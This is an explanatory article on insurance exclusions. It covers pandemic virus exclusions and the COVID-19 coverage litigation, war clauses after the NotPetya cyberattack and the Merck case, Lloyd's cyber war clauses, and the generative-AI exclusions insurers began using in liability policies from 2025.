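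ISO gave two main reasons. Property policies already excluded contaminants as a form of pollution, but courts sometimes read that exclusion narrowly, as the Illinois court had done with furnace fumes. ISO also worried that a pandemic would bring claims for losses that insurers had never meant to cover. It conceded that people could disagree about whether a germ damages property. Listeria spoils milk, for example, but a virus on a restaurant table may soon be gone.

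ISO told regulators that property policies had not been paying for contamination by disease, so by its account the exclusion did not reduce coverage. Insurers had made a similar claim about pollution in 1970. The virus exclusion, however, had no "sudden and accidental" exception to argue over, and regulators could see what it removed by reading its main sentence.

A smaller drafting organization, the American Association of Insurance Services, filed its own virus exclusion that November because of the threat of avian flu, Claims Journal (2006) reported. Insurers did not have to use either form. Cincinnati Insurance, which later fought many COVID-19 cases, usually sold policies without a virus exclusion.

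ISO's communicable-disease endorsement for CGL policies (May 2009 edition) excludes injuries that arise from passing on a disease, even if the victim says the business negligently failed to stop the spread. Few lawsuits depended on it during the pandemic. Hinshaw's *COVID-19 Coverage Litigation* counted 2,227 insurance suits by February 2022, and only 16 concerned liability. Customers who fell ill would have struggled to prove where they caught the virus.

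### The claims of 2020

In the spring of 2020, state and local governments ordered many businesses to close. An insurance trade group estimated that US companies with fewer than 100 employees were losing up to $431 billion a month. State regulators thought that 30% to 40% of businesses had business-interruption cover. By July, more than 184,000 businesses had claimed for COVID-19 losses, and insurers had paid fewer than 1% of those claims.

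Legislators in ten states introduced bills on the subject, and Representative Mike Thompson proposed a federal ban on denying such claims. An association of state insurance legislators replied that rewriting old contracts would violate the Constitution. The 2002 terrorism act had also changed existing policies, but only for future attacks.

The trade group estimated that paying every claim, whatever the policy said, would cost $1 trillion a month. The rating agency AM Best calculated that two months of retroactive cover could cost American insurers and reinsurers as much as half of their capital. That implies a cost well below $1 trillion a month, but it would still have left insurers much less money to pay claims from fires and hurricanes.

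### What counts as physical loss

A restaurant that sued its insurer might find that its policy excluded viruses. Even without that exclusion, business-interruption cover in the United States generally pays only when "direct physical loss of or damage to property" interrupts the business. Restaurants argued that they met this condition because they had lost the use of their dining rooms, and insurers answered that the rooms were intact.

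Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, built a database of the lawsuits. The table adds up the rulings he reported in March 2021 in *U.S. Covid 19 Insurance Litigation and the Future of Business Income Protection* (Baker, 2021). A ruling for the insurer usually ended the case, while most rulings for the policyholder only let it continue.

| Rulings won by insurers | Policy excluded viruses | Policy did not exclude viruses |
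|---|---|---|
| State courts | 19 of 32 (59%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Federal courts | 129 of 135 (96%) | 58 of 68 (85%) |
| All courts | 148 of 167 (89%) | 68 of 96 (71%) |

Virus exclusions helped insurers in both state and federal court, but which court heard the case mattered more. Insurers without an exclusion did better in federal court than insurers with one did in state court. In October 2020, insurers without an exclusion were losing most of the early rulings, according to posts collected in *Virus exclusions* (Baker, 2021). Federal judges then issued dozens of decisions in insurers' favor.

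Those judges mostly relied on the words "physical loss". *Reinfection* (Shugrue, Stempel and colleagues, 2021) examined 484 rulings from the same database, of which insurers had won 86%. In about 60% of the cases, the court held that property counts as damaged only if it undergoes something like a permanent structural change, and insurers won nearly all of those. These preliminary results suggest that the phrase gave insurers without a virus exclusion much of the protection that one would have provided. The law firm SDV later reviewed more than 600 decisions and found that insurers won 85% of cases even without a virus exclusion.

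Exclusions with looser wording sometimes failed. In New Hampshire, several insurers had sold cover to the same hotel group. A trial judge ruled for the one whose policy excluded viruses by name and against the others, whose policies excluded "microorganisms" without mentioning viruses. The state's supreme court later ruled for the others too, because it found no physical loss or damage.

*Companion Case Briefs* (Campbell 2025) describes the clearest comparison, two cases that the North Carolina Supreme Court decided on the same day in 2024. In one, sixteen restaurants and bars had Cincinnati policies with no virus exclusion. The court reasoned that "loss" must mean something different from "damage", since the policy listed both, and that a reasonable owner could take it to include losing the use of a restaurant. The court found Cincinnati's narrower reading reasonable too, so it followed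 the usual rule of reading ambiguous words against the insurer. It also noted that more than 80% of business-interruption policies excluded viruses or contamination and that Cincinnati's did not.

The other policyholder was Cato, a clothing chain with more than 1,300 stores. Its Zurich policy used almost the same wording for physical loss, and the court accepted that Cato had suffered such a loss. But the policy excluded contamination, which it defined to include viruses, so the court ruled against Cato.

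Few other businesses will benefit from the restaurants' victory. North Carolina policies generally allow only two or three years to sue, according to Robinson Cole's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025). Pennsylvania's supreme court, like nearly all the others, ruled for the insurer in a case brought by a dental practice. According to McGuireWoods' *North Carolina Supreme Court Unlocks the Door to COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage* (2024), Vermont is the only other state whose highest court sided with policyholders, and its ruling only let a shipbuilder's lawsuit go ahead.

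### The British test case

British insurers fared much worse because many of their policies covered disease without requiring property damage. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how insurers treat customers, agreed with eight insurers to bring a test case on behalf of policyholders. The case could affect about 700 types of policy and up to 370,000 policyholders, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021).

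A typical clause covered income lost because of a "notifiable" disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, within 25 miles of the business. Insurers argued that the government would have closed the whole country whether or not anyone near a particular pub had fallen ill. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). For example, if 10,000 cases led the government to close the pubs, it would have done the same after 9,999, so on the insurers' logic no case caused the closure. The court treated every case up to the date of the closure as an equal cause, so a pub needed to show only one case within 25 miles.

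The insurers also relied on clauses that adjust a claim for business trends. If a pub normally earned £10,000 a week but would have earned £1,000 in a pandemic with no local cases, they wanted to pay £1,000 for each week it was shut. The court told them to compare the pub's income with what it would have earned without a pandemic, which makes the loss £10,000, less any costs the pub saved. To reach this result, it had to overrule an earlier decision about a New Orleans hotel after a hurricane. Two of the judges had ruled for the insurer in that dispute, Lord Hamblen as a judge and Lord Leggatt as an arbitrator.

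The court dismissed all the insurers' appeals, though policyholders did not win every point. Under some policies, for instance, they still had to show that they could not use at least part of their premises, not just that using them was inconvenient. The insurers had probably been thinking of a local outbreak, such as Legionnaires' disease at a hotel. Their policies explicitly covered disease, but the wording did not limit what they would owe if it struck every policyholder at once.

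### The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act

On May 26, 2020, Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, modeled on the terrorism program. Insurers could choose whether to join, but those that did would have to offer pandemic cover. Once the industry's losses passed $250 million, each insurer would bear a deductible of 5% of its previous year's premiums, and the government would pay 95% of the rest, up to $750 billion a year (Carrier Management, 2020).

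An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and a $500 million loss would pay a $50 million deductible and 5% of the remaining $450 million, or $72.5 million in total. Under the 2026 terrorism rules it would pay $260 million. But the program might not have lasted through a long shutdown. If every small business had been insured, losses of $431 billion a month would have passed the cap in less than two months.

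The bill drew 29 cosponsors, all Democrats, and Congress took no major action on it after its introduction, according to ProPublica's *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (2020). Republicans on the housing and insurance subcommittee praised Maloney's effort but doubted the model. At a November 2020 hearing, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Insuring Against a Pandemic* (2023), Representative Steve Stivers said a pandemic is "orders of magnitude bigger" than a terrorist attack. He wanted to consider simple grants as well as insurance, and thought getting the plan right mattered more than finishing it quickly. Maloney replied that the government was certain to step in during the next crisis, so it should agree on the terms beforehand.

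Insurers did not want the bill either. Their main trade groups proposed that businesses buy protection for up to 80% of their revenue, with insurers collecting fees and a federal agency paying the claims. Chubb, a large insurer, suggested sharing the risk, with the industry covering up to $60 billion and the government up to $1.1 trillion. This disagreement made it harder for Congress to repeat what it did in 2002, when insurers had asked for a backstop together.

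American insurers also had less need for a public backstop than they had in 2002, when state rules left them holding some terrorism risk without reinsurance. By 2020, most property policies already excluded viruses, and American courts were siding with many of the insurers whose policies did not. Baker suggested in 2021 that losses in court might push insurers to support a backstop, and noted that European insurers favored one more than American insurers did. American insurers went on to win nearly all their appeals.

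Lenders also applied less pressure. A lack of terrorism cover had held up loans for large buildings, but virus exclusions had been common for more than a decade without a similar effect. The film and events industries did lobby for Maloney's bill, because they could not easily operate without cancellation cover.

### Can insurers spread a pandemic?

The insurers' main argument was that a pandemic strikes everywhere at once, so premiums from one state cannot pay for claims in another. State regulators agreed. *NAIC Supports Federal Backstop for Pandemic Business Interruption Risk* quotes their view that insurance is poorly suited to an event in which "virtually every policyholder suffers significant losses at the same time". But unlike the insurers, the regulators saw this as a reason to support a federal program.

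Life insurers cover pandemics. Trout explains that they use data on past epidemics and models of how diseases spread to estimate how many extra people might die. European solvency rules require them to hold capital for the possibility. COVID-19 did not surprise them, and they came through it fairly well. Property insurers had not planned for long lockdowns and took heavy losses on business interruption. Trout adds that many of them thought they had excluded the risk and then lost in court, which is much truer of Britain than of the United States.

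Trout credits life insurers' planning, but the size of the shock also mattered. Suppose a life insurer has 100,000 policyholders, of whom 500 die in a normal year. A pandemic that raises deaths by 20% adds 100 claims. A property insurer that covers 100,000 restaurants against closure could get 100,000 claims from one government order. With better modeling, that insurer could have estimated how much it might owe, but the cover would still have been unaffordable. COVID-19 deaths were also concentrated among older people, who tend to have less life insurance. A disease that mostly killed working-age parents would cost life insurers much more.

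### Aid after the event

Congress paid businesses directly instead. The Paycheck Protection Program, created in March 2020, offered loans that the government would forgive if a business spent the money on costs such as wages and rent. The first $349 billion ran out within two weeks, and Congress added more. The program helped many companies pay their bills, but it did not replace their lost income. Baker argued that insurers could have targeted the money better because they know how to assess losses and check claims.

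The aid also weakened the case for a permanent scheme. Representative Patrick McHenry, the committee's senior Republican, said at the hearing that the program had saved millions of small businesses and that Congress should build on it. Businesses that expect similar help next time have less reason to pay for pandemic cover, an effect economists call "charity hazard".

No federal backstop for pandemic business losses appears to exist as of December 2026. In another pandemic, a restaurant whose policy has the standard virus exclusion would depend on Congress to send money after it had closed.

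## War exclusions and the NotPetya cyberattack

After the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017, insurers relied on one of the oldest exclusions in property insurance, the war clause, to deny claims. They argued that the clause applied because a government had released the malware. Two New Jersey courts disagreed. Insurers have since adopted new war clauses for cyberattacks, but these clauses remain largely untested.

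### What war clauses were for

Insurers at Lloyd's of London began excluding war from marine policies as early as the eighteenth century, because wars had made shipping more dangerous. An expert witness gave this history in the drug company Merck's lawsuit, which led to the main ruling on NotPetya, the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Shipowners could buy separate war-risk policies to fill the gap. The phrase "hostile or warlike action", or something close to it, has appeared in war clauses since the 1950s, and the insurers in the case agreed that property policies always contain such a clause.

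The same court had explained the purpose of these clauses in 1992. Insurers calculate premiums from civilian accidents and deaths, which are a poor guide to losses in a war zone. Wars also cause losses for many policyholders at once.

Merck's policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, a military force, or an agent of either. The words "in time of peace" gave insurers some reason to think the clause did not require a war.

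### Merck's policies and the attack

Merck had 26 all-risks property policies for the year that began on June 1, 2017. Together they covered up to $1.75 billion of losses above a $150 million deductible. They were not cyber policies, but they defined physical damage to include the corruption of data and software. Merck therefore avoided the argument over "physical loss" that defeated many restaurants' claims during the pandemic, and its claim depended only on whether an exclusion applied.

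NotPetya reached Merck through M.E. Doc, accounting software that the company's office in Ukraine used to send tax and invoice data to the Ukrainian government. Hackers had broken into the software maker's systems and hidden a backdoor, or secret way in, inside the program's updates. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically and installed the altered versions.

On June 27, NotPetya infected about 10,000 Merck machines around the world in 90 seconds, about 20,000 in five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000. The malware scrambled files and displayed a ransom demand. Some victims paid within hours, but most users could not recover their data. Merck said the attack disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales, and put its losses at more than $1.4 billion (Liberatore, 2023, *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*).

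NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the largest oil producer. The White House nevertheless blamed Russia in February 2018, calling the attack part of an "ongoing effort to destabilize Ukraine", as K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) recounts. A consultant hired by the insurers also concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organized it. Russia denied involvement.

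Merck sued 15 insurers and eight reinsurers in August 2018, and most of the insurers formally refused to pay later that month. Many settled over the next few years. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still disputing $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's cover.

### Two readings of "hostile"

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya, so their case depended on the word "hostile". They wanted the court to read it as broadly as possible, to include anything "adverse" or "unfriendly". Under this reading, the clause excluded any harm a government caused out of ill will, even though Merck was not the intended target. A lawyer for AIG called Merck's losses "collateral damage" from an attack on Ukraine and told the judges that "cyber is a battlefield".

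The wording gives the insurers some support. "Hostile" would be redundant if it meant the same as "warlike", and insurers had made the same argument about "sudden" and "accidental" in the pollution clause. The exclusion also lists governments separately from armed forces, which suggests that a government could take hostile action without using its armed forces.

The appeals court rejected the broad reading, following the usual rule of reading exclusions narrowly. The clause did not exclude government action "motivated by ill will", and the judges thought its plain meaning required military action. Applying it to malware in a civilian company's accounting software would have meant stretching "hostile" to "its outer limit". The judges did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible, because the clause would not have applied even if it was.

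The broad reading would also exclude losses that few people would call war risks. If ill will were enough to trigger the exclusion, an all-risks policy would not pay when a foreign official smashed a company's machinery to settle a grudge.

The appeals court also quoted another reason given by the trial judge, Thomas Walsh. He said both sides knew that cyberattacks were becoming more common and that some came from governments, yet insurers "did nothing to change the language". Walsh concluded that Merck could expect the clause to apply only to traditional warfare. Insurance law professors added that insurers could have used existing clauses that limited cyber cover. Merck's policies had a separate exclusion for computers that misread dates, so the insurers knew how to exclude a computer problem.

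The insurers' trade association replied that nobody can list every event in advance, and that a broad exclusion is useful because it applies to events its drafters did not foresee. The association's lawyer warned that the ruling would "put into doubt" other exclusions of this type. Insurers do use broad wording this way, but an all-risks policy also covers causes of damage that nobody foresaw. When both the coverage and the exclusion could apply to a new risk, American courts usually favor the policyholder, so an insurer that wants to exclude the risk has to name it.

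### The earlier war cases

No court had applied a war clause to a cyberattack before, so the judges looked at older disputes. The table shows the main ones they discussed in their opinion.

| Case | What happened | Did the court treat the loss as war? |
|---|---|---|
| *Vanderbilt* (1920) | A passenger died when a German submarine sank the Lusitania | Yes |
| *Queen Insurance* (1922) | Two ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation | No |
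| *Stanbery* (1953) | A mine killed an American soldier in Korea | Yes |
| *International Dairy* (1970) | A flare dropped by an aircraft burned a milk plant near Saigon | Yes |
| *Pan Am* (1974) | Hijackers took an airliner to Beirut, and an explosion later destroyed it | No |
| *Holiday Inns* (1983) | Fighting between factions damaged a hotel in Beirut | No |
| *Diamond Shamrock* (1992) | Vietnam veterans sued a maker of the herbicide Agent Orange | Yes |
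| *Universal Cable* (2019) | Hamas fired rockets into Israel | No |

The appeals court concluded that judges had never applied such clauses without "a clear war or concerted military action". The record supports that, but *Pan Am*, *Holiday Inns* and *Universal Cable* help Merck less because they depended largely on who was fighting. The hijackers, the Beirut factions and Hamas were not governments, whereas the insurers accused a government of releasing NotPetya.

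The Lusitania and Saigon cases also show that a civilian with no part in a war can lose cover because of it. At the hearing, Judge Heidi Currier had asked how NotPetya could be warlike when so much of the damage was in the United States, where Merck suffered more than 80% of its losses. The Lusitania claim failed despite the ship's distance from the fighting, so it is hard to see why distance should decide Merck's claim.

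The convoy case is closer to NotPetya. The ships were sailing together only because of the war, but the court blamed the collision on the navigators, so the owners could not claim on their war-risk policy. The New Jersey judges thought NotPetya's connection to any military objective was just as weak.

The judges may have dismissed the connection between NotPetya and the war in Ukraine too quickly. Their opinion says the attack took place "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict", but forces backed by Russia had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and the American government had described NotPetya as part of Russia's campaign against the country. A judge could accept that connection and still rule for Merck, because disrupting businesses through their tax software is not obviously a military act. The ruling would then depend on the kind of attack, so it would be less useful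 to a company caught in an attack on, say, an army's supply system.

The court declined to say which cyberattacks the clause might exclude.

### The settlements

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the court was due to review the case, according to Commercial Risk's *Cyber war debate rumbles on as Merck settles with insurers*. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential.

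The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich over NotPetya and also settled. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* values the settlements at $1.4 billion for Merck and $100 million for Mondelez, but these figures are more likely to be the losses the companies claimed. Merck's $150 million deductible would have limited the insurance payment on a $1.4 billion loss to about $1.25 billion, even if Merck had won completely.

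Because both companies settled, no state's highest court has ruled on whether the old wording excludes a government's cyberattack. The appeals court's opinion stands in New Jersey, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. No court decided how an insurer proves that a government was behind an attack. *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, suggests that an English court might well reach a different conclusion about the war clause.

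The settlement made sense for the insurers because a loss in the state supreme court would have set a stronger precedent against every insurer with similar wording. They could still change the clause in future policies.

### From silent to affirmative cyber cover

NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion, according to Trout, but did not disrupt the cyber insurance market. Cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, was 32.4% in the year of the attack, lower than in the years before. Prices stayed stable until 2019. Trout concludes that insurers had priced the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks fairly well.

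This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ratio measures policies sold as cyber insurance, and Merck claimed on property policies. The Merck and Mondelez claims add up to about $1.5 billion, or half of Trout's total. Merck's insurers also refused to pay in 2018 and contested the claim for years, so their payments could not have appeared in the 2017 figures. The cyber market may have stayed calm only because much of the cost fell on insurers who had not charged for the risk.

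Carrier Management reported that the case drew insurers' attention to the cyber risk inside their other policies. By then, British regulators had pressed insurers to deal with silent cyber cover. After the regulators asked for action plans in 2019, Lloyd's required its insurers to either exclude cyber losses or cover them explicitly, one class of policy at a time. Lloyd's (2022) told an advisory committee of the US Treasury that it had completed the last of four stages in July 2021.

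Simmons & Simmons blames the deadlines for inconsistent wording, and notes that insurers outside Lloyd's can still issue policies that don't mention cyber risks. If hackers cause a fire at a factory, for example, the property policy may exclude the damage, cover it or not mention it. Sometimes several policies cover the same attack. In a case involving a British housing trust, three policies potentially covered one cyber loss, and each was written to pay only after the others. The court treated these clauses as canceling each other out and let the trust choose which insurer to claim from. The insurers could then ask one another to contribute.

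Affirmative cover has nonetheless become a large business. American companies paid about $9.46 billion for cyber insurance in 2025, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). Insurers received 20% more claims than the year before, and their loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%. Even so, prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row.

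The cyber insurance market has not yet faced its worst case. Trout lists a 2023 estimate that the worst cyber catastrophe in 250 years would cost American insurers $30 billion, about three years of premiums at the 2025 level. Insurers have stayed profitable partly because their policies exclude or limit many catastrophes, including war.

### The Lloyd's clauses

The trade body for insurers at Lloyd's published four model war clauses for cyber policies on November 25, 2021, less than two weeks before Walsh ruled for Merck. In August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Lloyd's required every standalone cyber policy sold there from March 31, 2023 to exclude certain state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) noted that Lloyd's policies could then cover less than those of competitors elsewhere, although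 Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the change.

Under the minimum rules, a policy must exclude war and any state-backed cyberattack that "significantly impairs" a country's ability to function or its security. The clause should state whether the policy still covers computers outside the affected country and how the insurer and policyholder will decide which state was responsible.

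Insurers and brokers wrote many versions, and Lloyd's sorted them into numbered types. The table, based on *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Lloyd's, 2024), compares the five types that met the minimum requirements.

| Type | Cyberattack that is part of a war | Other state-backed cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2 | Excluded | Excluded if it significantly impairs a state |
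| 3 | Excluded | Same as Type 2, but losses outside the impaired state stay covered |
| 4 | Excluded only inside the warring states | Same as Type 3 |
| 5 | Same as Type 2 or 3 | Replaces the impairment test with two others: a military response by the state, and widespread damage to infrastructure |

If Merck had owned a cyber policy with one of these clauses in 2017 and its insurer could prove that Russia was responsible, a Type 1 clause would have excluded everything. If NotPetya significantly impaired Ukraine but was not part of a war, Type 2 would also have excluded everything, while Type 3 would have left Merck's American losses of at least $1.1 billion covered. If the attack was part of a war between Russia and Ukraine, Type 3 would have excluded everything too, and only Type 4 would have covered the American losses.

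So even the rewritten clauses would not have avoided the argument over whether NotPetya was part of a war. They do remove the argument that war requires soldiers or weapons, because the model clauses apply to any use of a computer system on behalf of a state to "deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information" in another state. That would presumably include an attack a state carried out with AI.

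"Significantly impairs" is also open to dispute. The model clauses depend on whether an attack had a "major detrimental impact" on a country's essential functions (Recamara, 2026, *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*). An attack that shut down the power grid for a month would surely qualify. Simmons & Simmons asks how long the damage has to last, and whether the exclusion still applies if a country restores its security quickly.

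The clauses are an imperfect way to limit correlated losses, as Lloyd's has acknowledged. Some state-backed attacks hit only one company, and some widespread failures do not involve a state. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to estimates collected by Trout. A war clause would also not exclude a worm like NotPetya if a criminal gang released it. Lloyd's justified its focus on states by arguing that their attacks may aim to disrupt a whole country.

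### Who decides which state did it

Under the model clauses, the main evidence of responsibility is whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are has blamed another state. For Merck's American computers, that would have been the US government, which blamed Russia nearly eight months after the attack. Merck might have had to wait that long to learn whether its insurer would pay.

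A government statement blaming a state for an attack saves each insurer from running its own investigation, but it lets a diplomatic decision settle a private claim. A government may have reasons to accuse a rival on thin evidence, or to stay silent when the evidence is strong. K&L Gates notes that the White House departed from its usual practice when it blamed Russia for NotPetya. Simmons & Simmons expects some insurers to pay for the emergency response to an attack while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

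Some insurers now leave the attribution rule out. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists more than 30 approved wordings, with a warning on a little over a third of them that they contain no such rule. An insurer that uses one of these must explain to Lloyd's how it expects to settle attribution. In court, it would have to prove with ordinary evidence that the exclusion applies, so the omission probably helps policyholders. Several clauses also keep cover when an attack affects only the policyholder, even if that company's failure disrupts a whole country.

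Cyber war clauses vary between insurers, which makes each future court ruling less useful. When ISO wrote a single pollution clause, a decision in one state could guide most insurers there, but a ruling on one insurer's cyber war clause might not apply to another's. Outside Lloyd's, many insurers still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War. Many American cyber policies also include an exception that restores cover for "cyberterrorism", which some define broadly enough to include an attack with political aims.

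### The Stryker attack and the return of war cover

On March 11, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel had begun striking Iran, a cyberattack shut down the global operations of Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. Handala, a pro-Iranian group, took credit and claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, but demanded no ransom, according to Araullo (2026), in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*.

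The attack on Stryker raises most of the questions that the Merck settlement left open. Unlike NotPetya, as the New Jersey judges described it, the attack happened during what was clearly an armed conflict involving the victim's own country. Stryker also has a $450 million contract with the US Department of Defense, so an insurer could argue that the attackers had a military aim. But Stryker is still a civilian business that makes hospital equipment, and its closure probably didn't stop the United States from functioning.

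On the day of the attack, neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). *Iran-linked cyberattack sparks policy debate* reports that Moody's later called the attack the first confirmed Iranian one of the war. Simmons & Simmons thinks that a group's open loyalty to a state is useful evidence that the state sponsored a particular attack, but not proof.

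Insurers have begun selling the cover they had excluded. Lloyd's prepared for this in May 2024 by announcing a ban on Type 4 clauses in policies starting from January 2025. An insurer that wanted to cover cyberattacks carried out as part of a conventional war would have to do so explicitly, for example in a separate product. Lloyd's also created a new accounting category for this business to track how much of the risk its insurers were taking on.

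On April 27, 2026, the insurer Canopius (2026) launched a policy that covers state-sponsored cyberattacks during a physical war, as well as cyberattacks that disrupt a country when there is no war. Canopius sells it on a "limited basis" alongside ordinary cyber policies on which it is the lead insurer, according to InsuranceERM's *Canopius brings out cyber war product* (2026). A broker arranged the first policy under the program by early June. In July, Antares, an insurer at Lloyd's, backed a similar product for American power, water and gas companies, with caps on each customer's claims and on the total.

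These products resemble the old war-risk policies for ships. Because they also cover state-backed attacks, a claim is less likely to depend on a dispute over who was behind an attack. The caps let the insurer calculate the most it could lose, but they could leave a utility to bear much of the cost of a long blackout. The products are too new to have a record of claims or prices.

The reinsurer Swiss Re argued in September 2026 that "extreme cyber accumulation", meaning a cyberattack that hits a huge number of policyholders at once, is by definition more than the private sector can bear (Hinton 2026, *Swiss Re*). Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on that risk, but its worry seems reasonable given the $30 billion estimate for one catastrophe.

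The federal terrorism program might not cover cyberattacks. Recamara reports that Congress's Government Accountability Office has repeatedly found the program's certification test a poor fit for them. A state could shut down a pipeline and cause enormous economic damage without meeting the test. In March 2026 the Treasury asked the public whether it should update the program to deal better with cyber losses.

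## Exclusions for artificial intelligence since 2025

Insurers rewrote their cyber war clauses after NotPetya cost them billions of dollars, but they began excluding artificial intelligence before it had caused a comparable loss. Until 2025 most liability policies did not mention AI, so they covered harm caused by AI like any other harm. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", after the older debate over silent cyber cover. Lyons explains the term in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) and thinks insurers are repeating what they did in that debate, only faster.

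ISO has written optional forms that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Some insurers have also written their own exclusions for policies that protect company directors and professionals, and these exclusions can apply to any kind of AI.

### ISO's three endorsements

ISO published general liability exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026. Insurers had asked for the exclusions, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big I, the trade association for independent insurance agents. Under the broadest form, CG 40 47, the policy does not apply to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI (reprinted in PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

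A CGL policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, invasion of privacy and the theft of advertising ideas. An insurer worried about AI-written advertisements but not physical injuries can use CG 40 48, which changes only Coverage B. CG 35 08 is for businesses that buy a separate policy for their products and finished work, such as a deck that collapses a year after the builder leaves.

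| Form | Policy it changes | Injury or damage from generative AI | Defamation or advertising claim from generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Covered | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Excluded | Not part of this policy |

All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". They give text, images, audio, video and code as examples. Verisk told Big I that it based the definition on ones from government sources and the NAIC.

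The word "responses" in the definition could cause disputes over what counts as generative AI. Lyons describes a factory whose AI camera system inspects products and, because of bad calibration, passes an entire defective batch. Most engineers would not call this generative AI, since the system only sorts good products from bad ones. But an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response, and the definition has no exception for systems that only classify. The manufacturer could reply that ISO must have meant the word "generative" to limit the exclusion.

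### How far "arising out of" reaches

Big I mentions a lawsuit in which parents alleged that information from a chatbot had contributed to their child's suicide. Most businesses would face a more ordinary version of that claim. For example, a customer who weighs 280 pounds might ask the chatbot on a hardware store's website whether a ladder is strong enough, and the chatbot might wrongly say yes. If the ladder breaks, the injured customer could sue the store for $600,000.

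If the store's CGL policy does not mention AI, the insurer pays for the store's lawyers and for any damages up to the policy's limit. The same is true if the insurer has attached CG 40 48, because the customer's injury falls under Coverage A. If the insurer has attached CG 40 47, it will probably pay nothing.

The insurer could make the same argument when AI played a smaller part:

- a salesperson asked the chatbot and repeated its answer to the customer;
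- the ladder's manufacturer used AI to write the instructions, and the store only sold the ladder;
- the store used no AI at all, but the customer had asked a chatbot on their own phone.

The form does not specify whose AI must be involved or how much it must contribute. American courts often take "arising out of" to require only some causal connection, not the main cause, although some read the phrase more narrowly in exclusions. On the usual reading, the exclusion would probably apply to the salesperson and the manufacturer's instructions. It might even apply to the customer's phone, but few store owners would expect to lose their cover because of an app they had never seen. A court could limit the exclusion to AI that the business itself used, much as some courts limited the pollution exclusion to environmental pollution.

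Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, warns in Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, that the exclusion could also apply to a contractor who used AI for only one estimate or design decision on a job. The law firm Lathrop GPM also thinks that incidental use may be enough for the exclusion to apply, and that it doesn't matter whether the business built the AI tool or got it from someone else.

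The link between AI and an injury can be even less direct. A white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and a company that sells AI tools for accident investigations considers a business that uses AI to investigate one workplace accident and then has another accident. The insurer might refuse the second claim if the AI's output had contributed to the injury, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

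These are lawyers' and vendors' predictions, and insurers may not interpret the wording so broadly. But a small business that has to pay for its own defense can lose a lot of money even if it would have won in court. In most states, an insurer has to defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. The insurer would therefore probably have to defend the store if the customer blamed a cracked rung as well as the chatbot, but might not if the customer blamed only the chatbot.

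### Absolute exclusions

W.R. Berkley, an American commercial insurer, went much further than ISO. Its "absolute" exclusion removes coverage for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley wrote it for three types of policy. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders. Errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance pays when a client sues over bad professional work. Fiduciary insurance protects the people who manage employees' pensions and other benefits.

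The exclusion applies even when the use of AI is only "alleged". Suppose a client sues an accounting firm over a mistake in a tax return and claims that the firm relied on AI. The insurer could refuse to defend the firm even if the firm can prove that a person prepared the return by hand.

Berkley also defined AI broadly. Reuters (2025) found that the definition, adapted from one by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers far more than chatbots and image generators and might include statistical models. If it does, an insurer could invoke the exclusion over a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. Another insurer, Cincinnati, filed an exclusion that combines the OECD's definition of AI with the White House's definition of generative AI.

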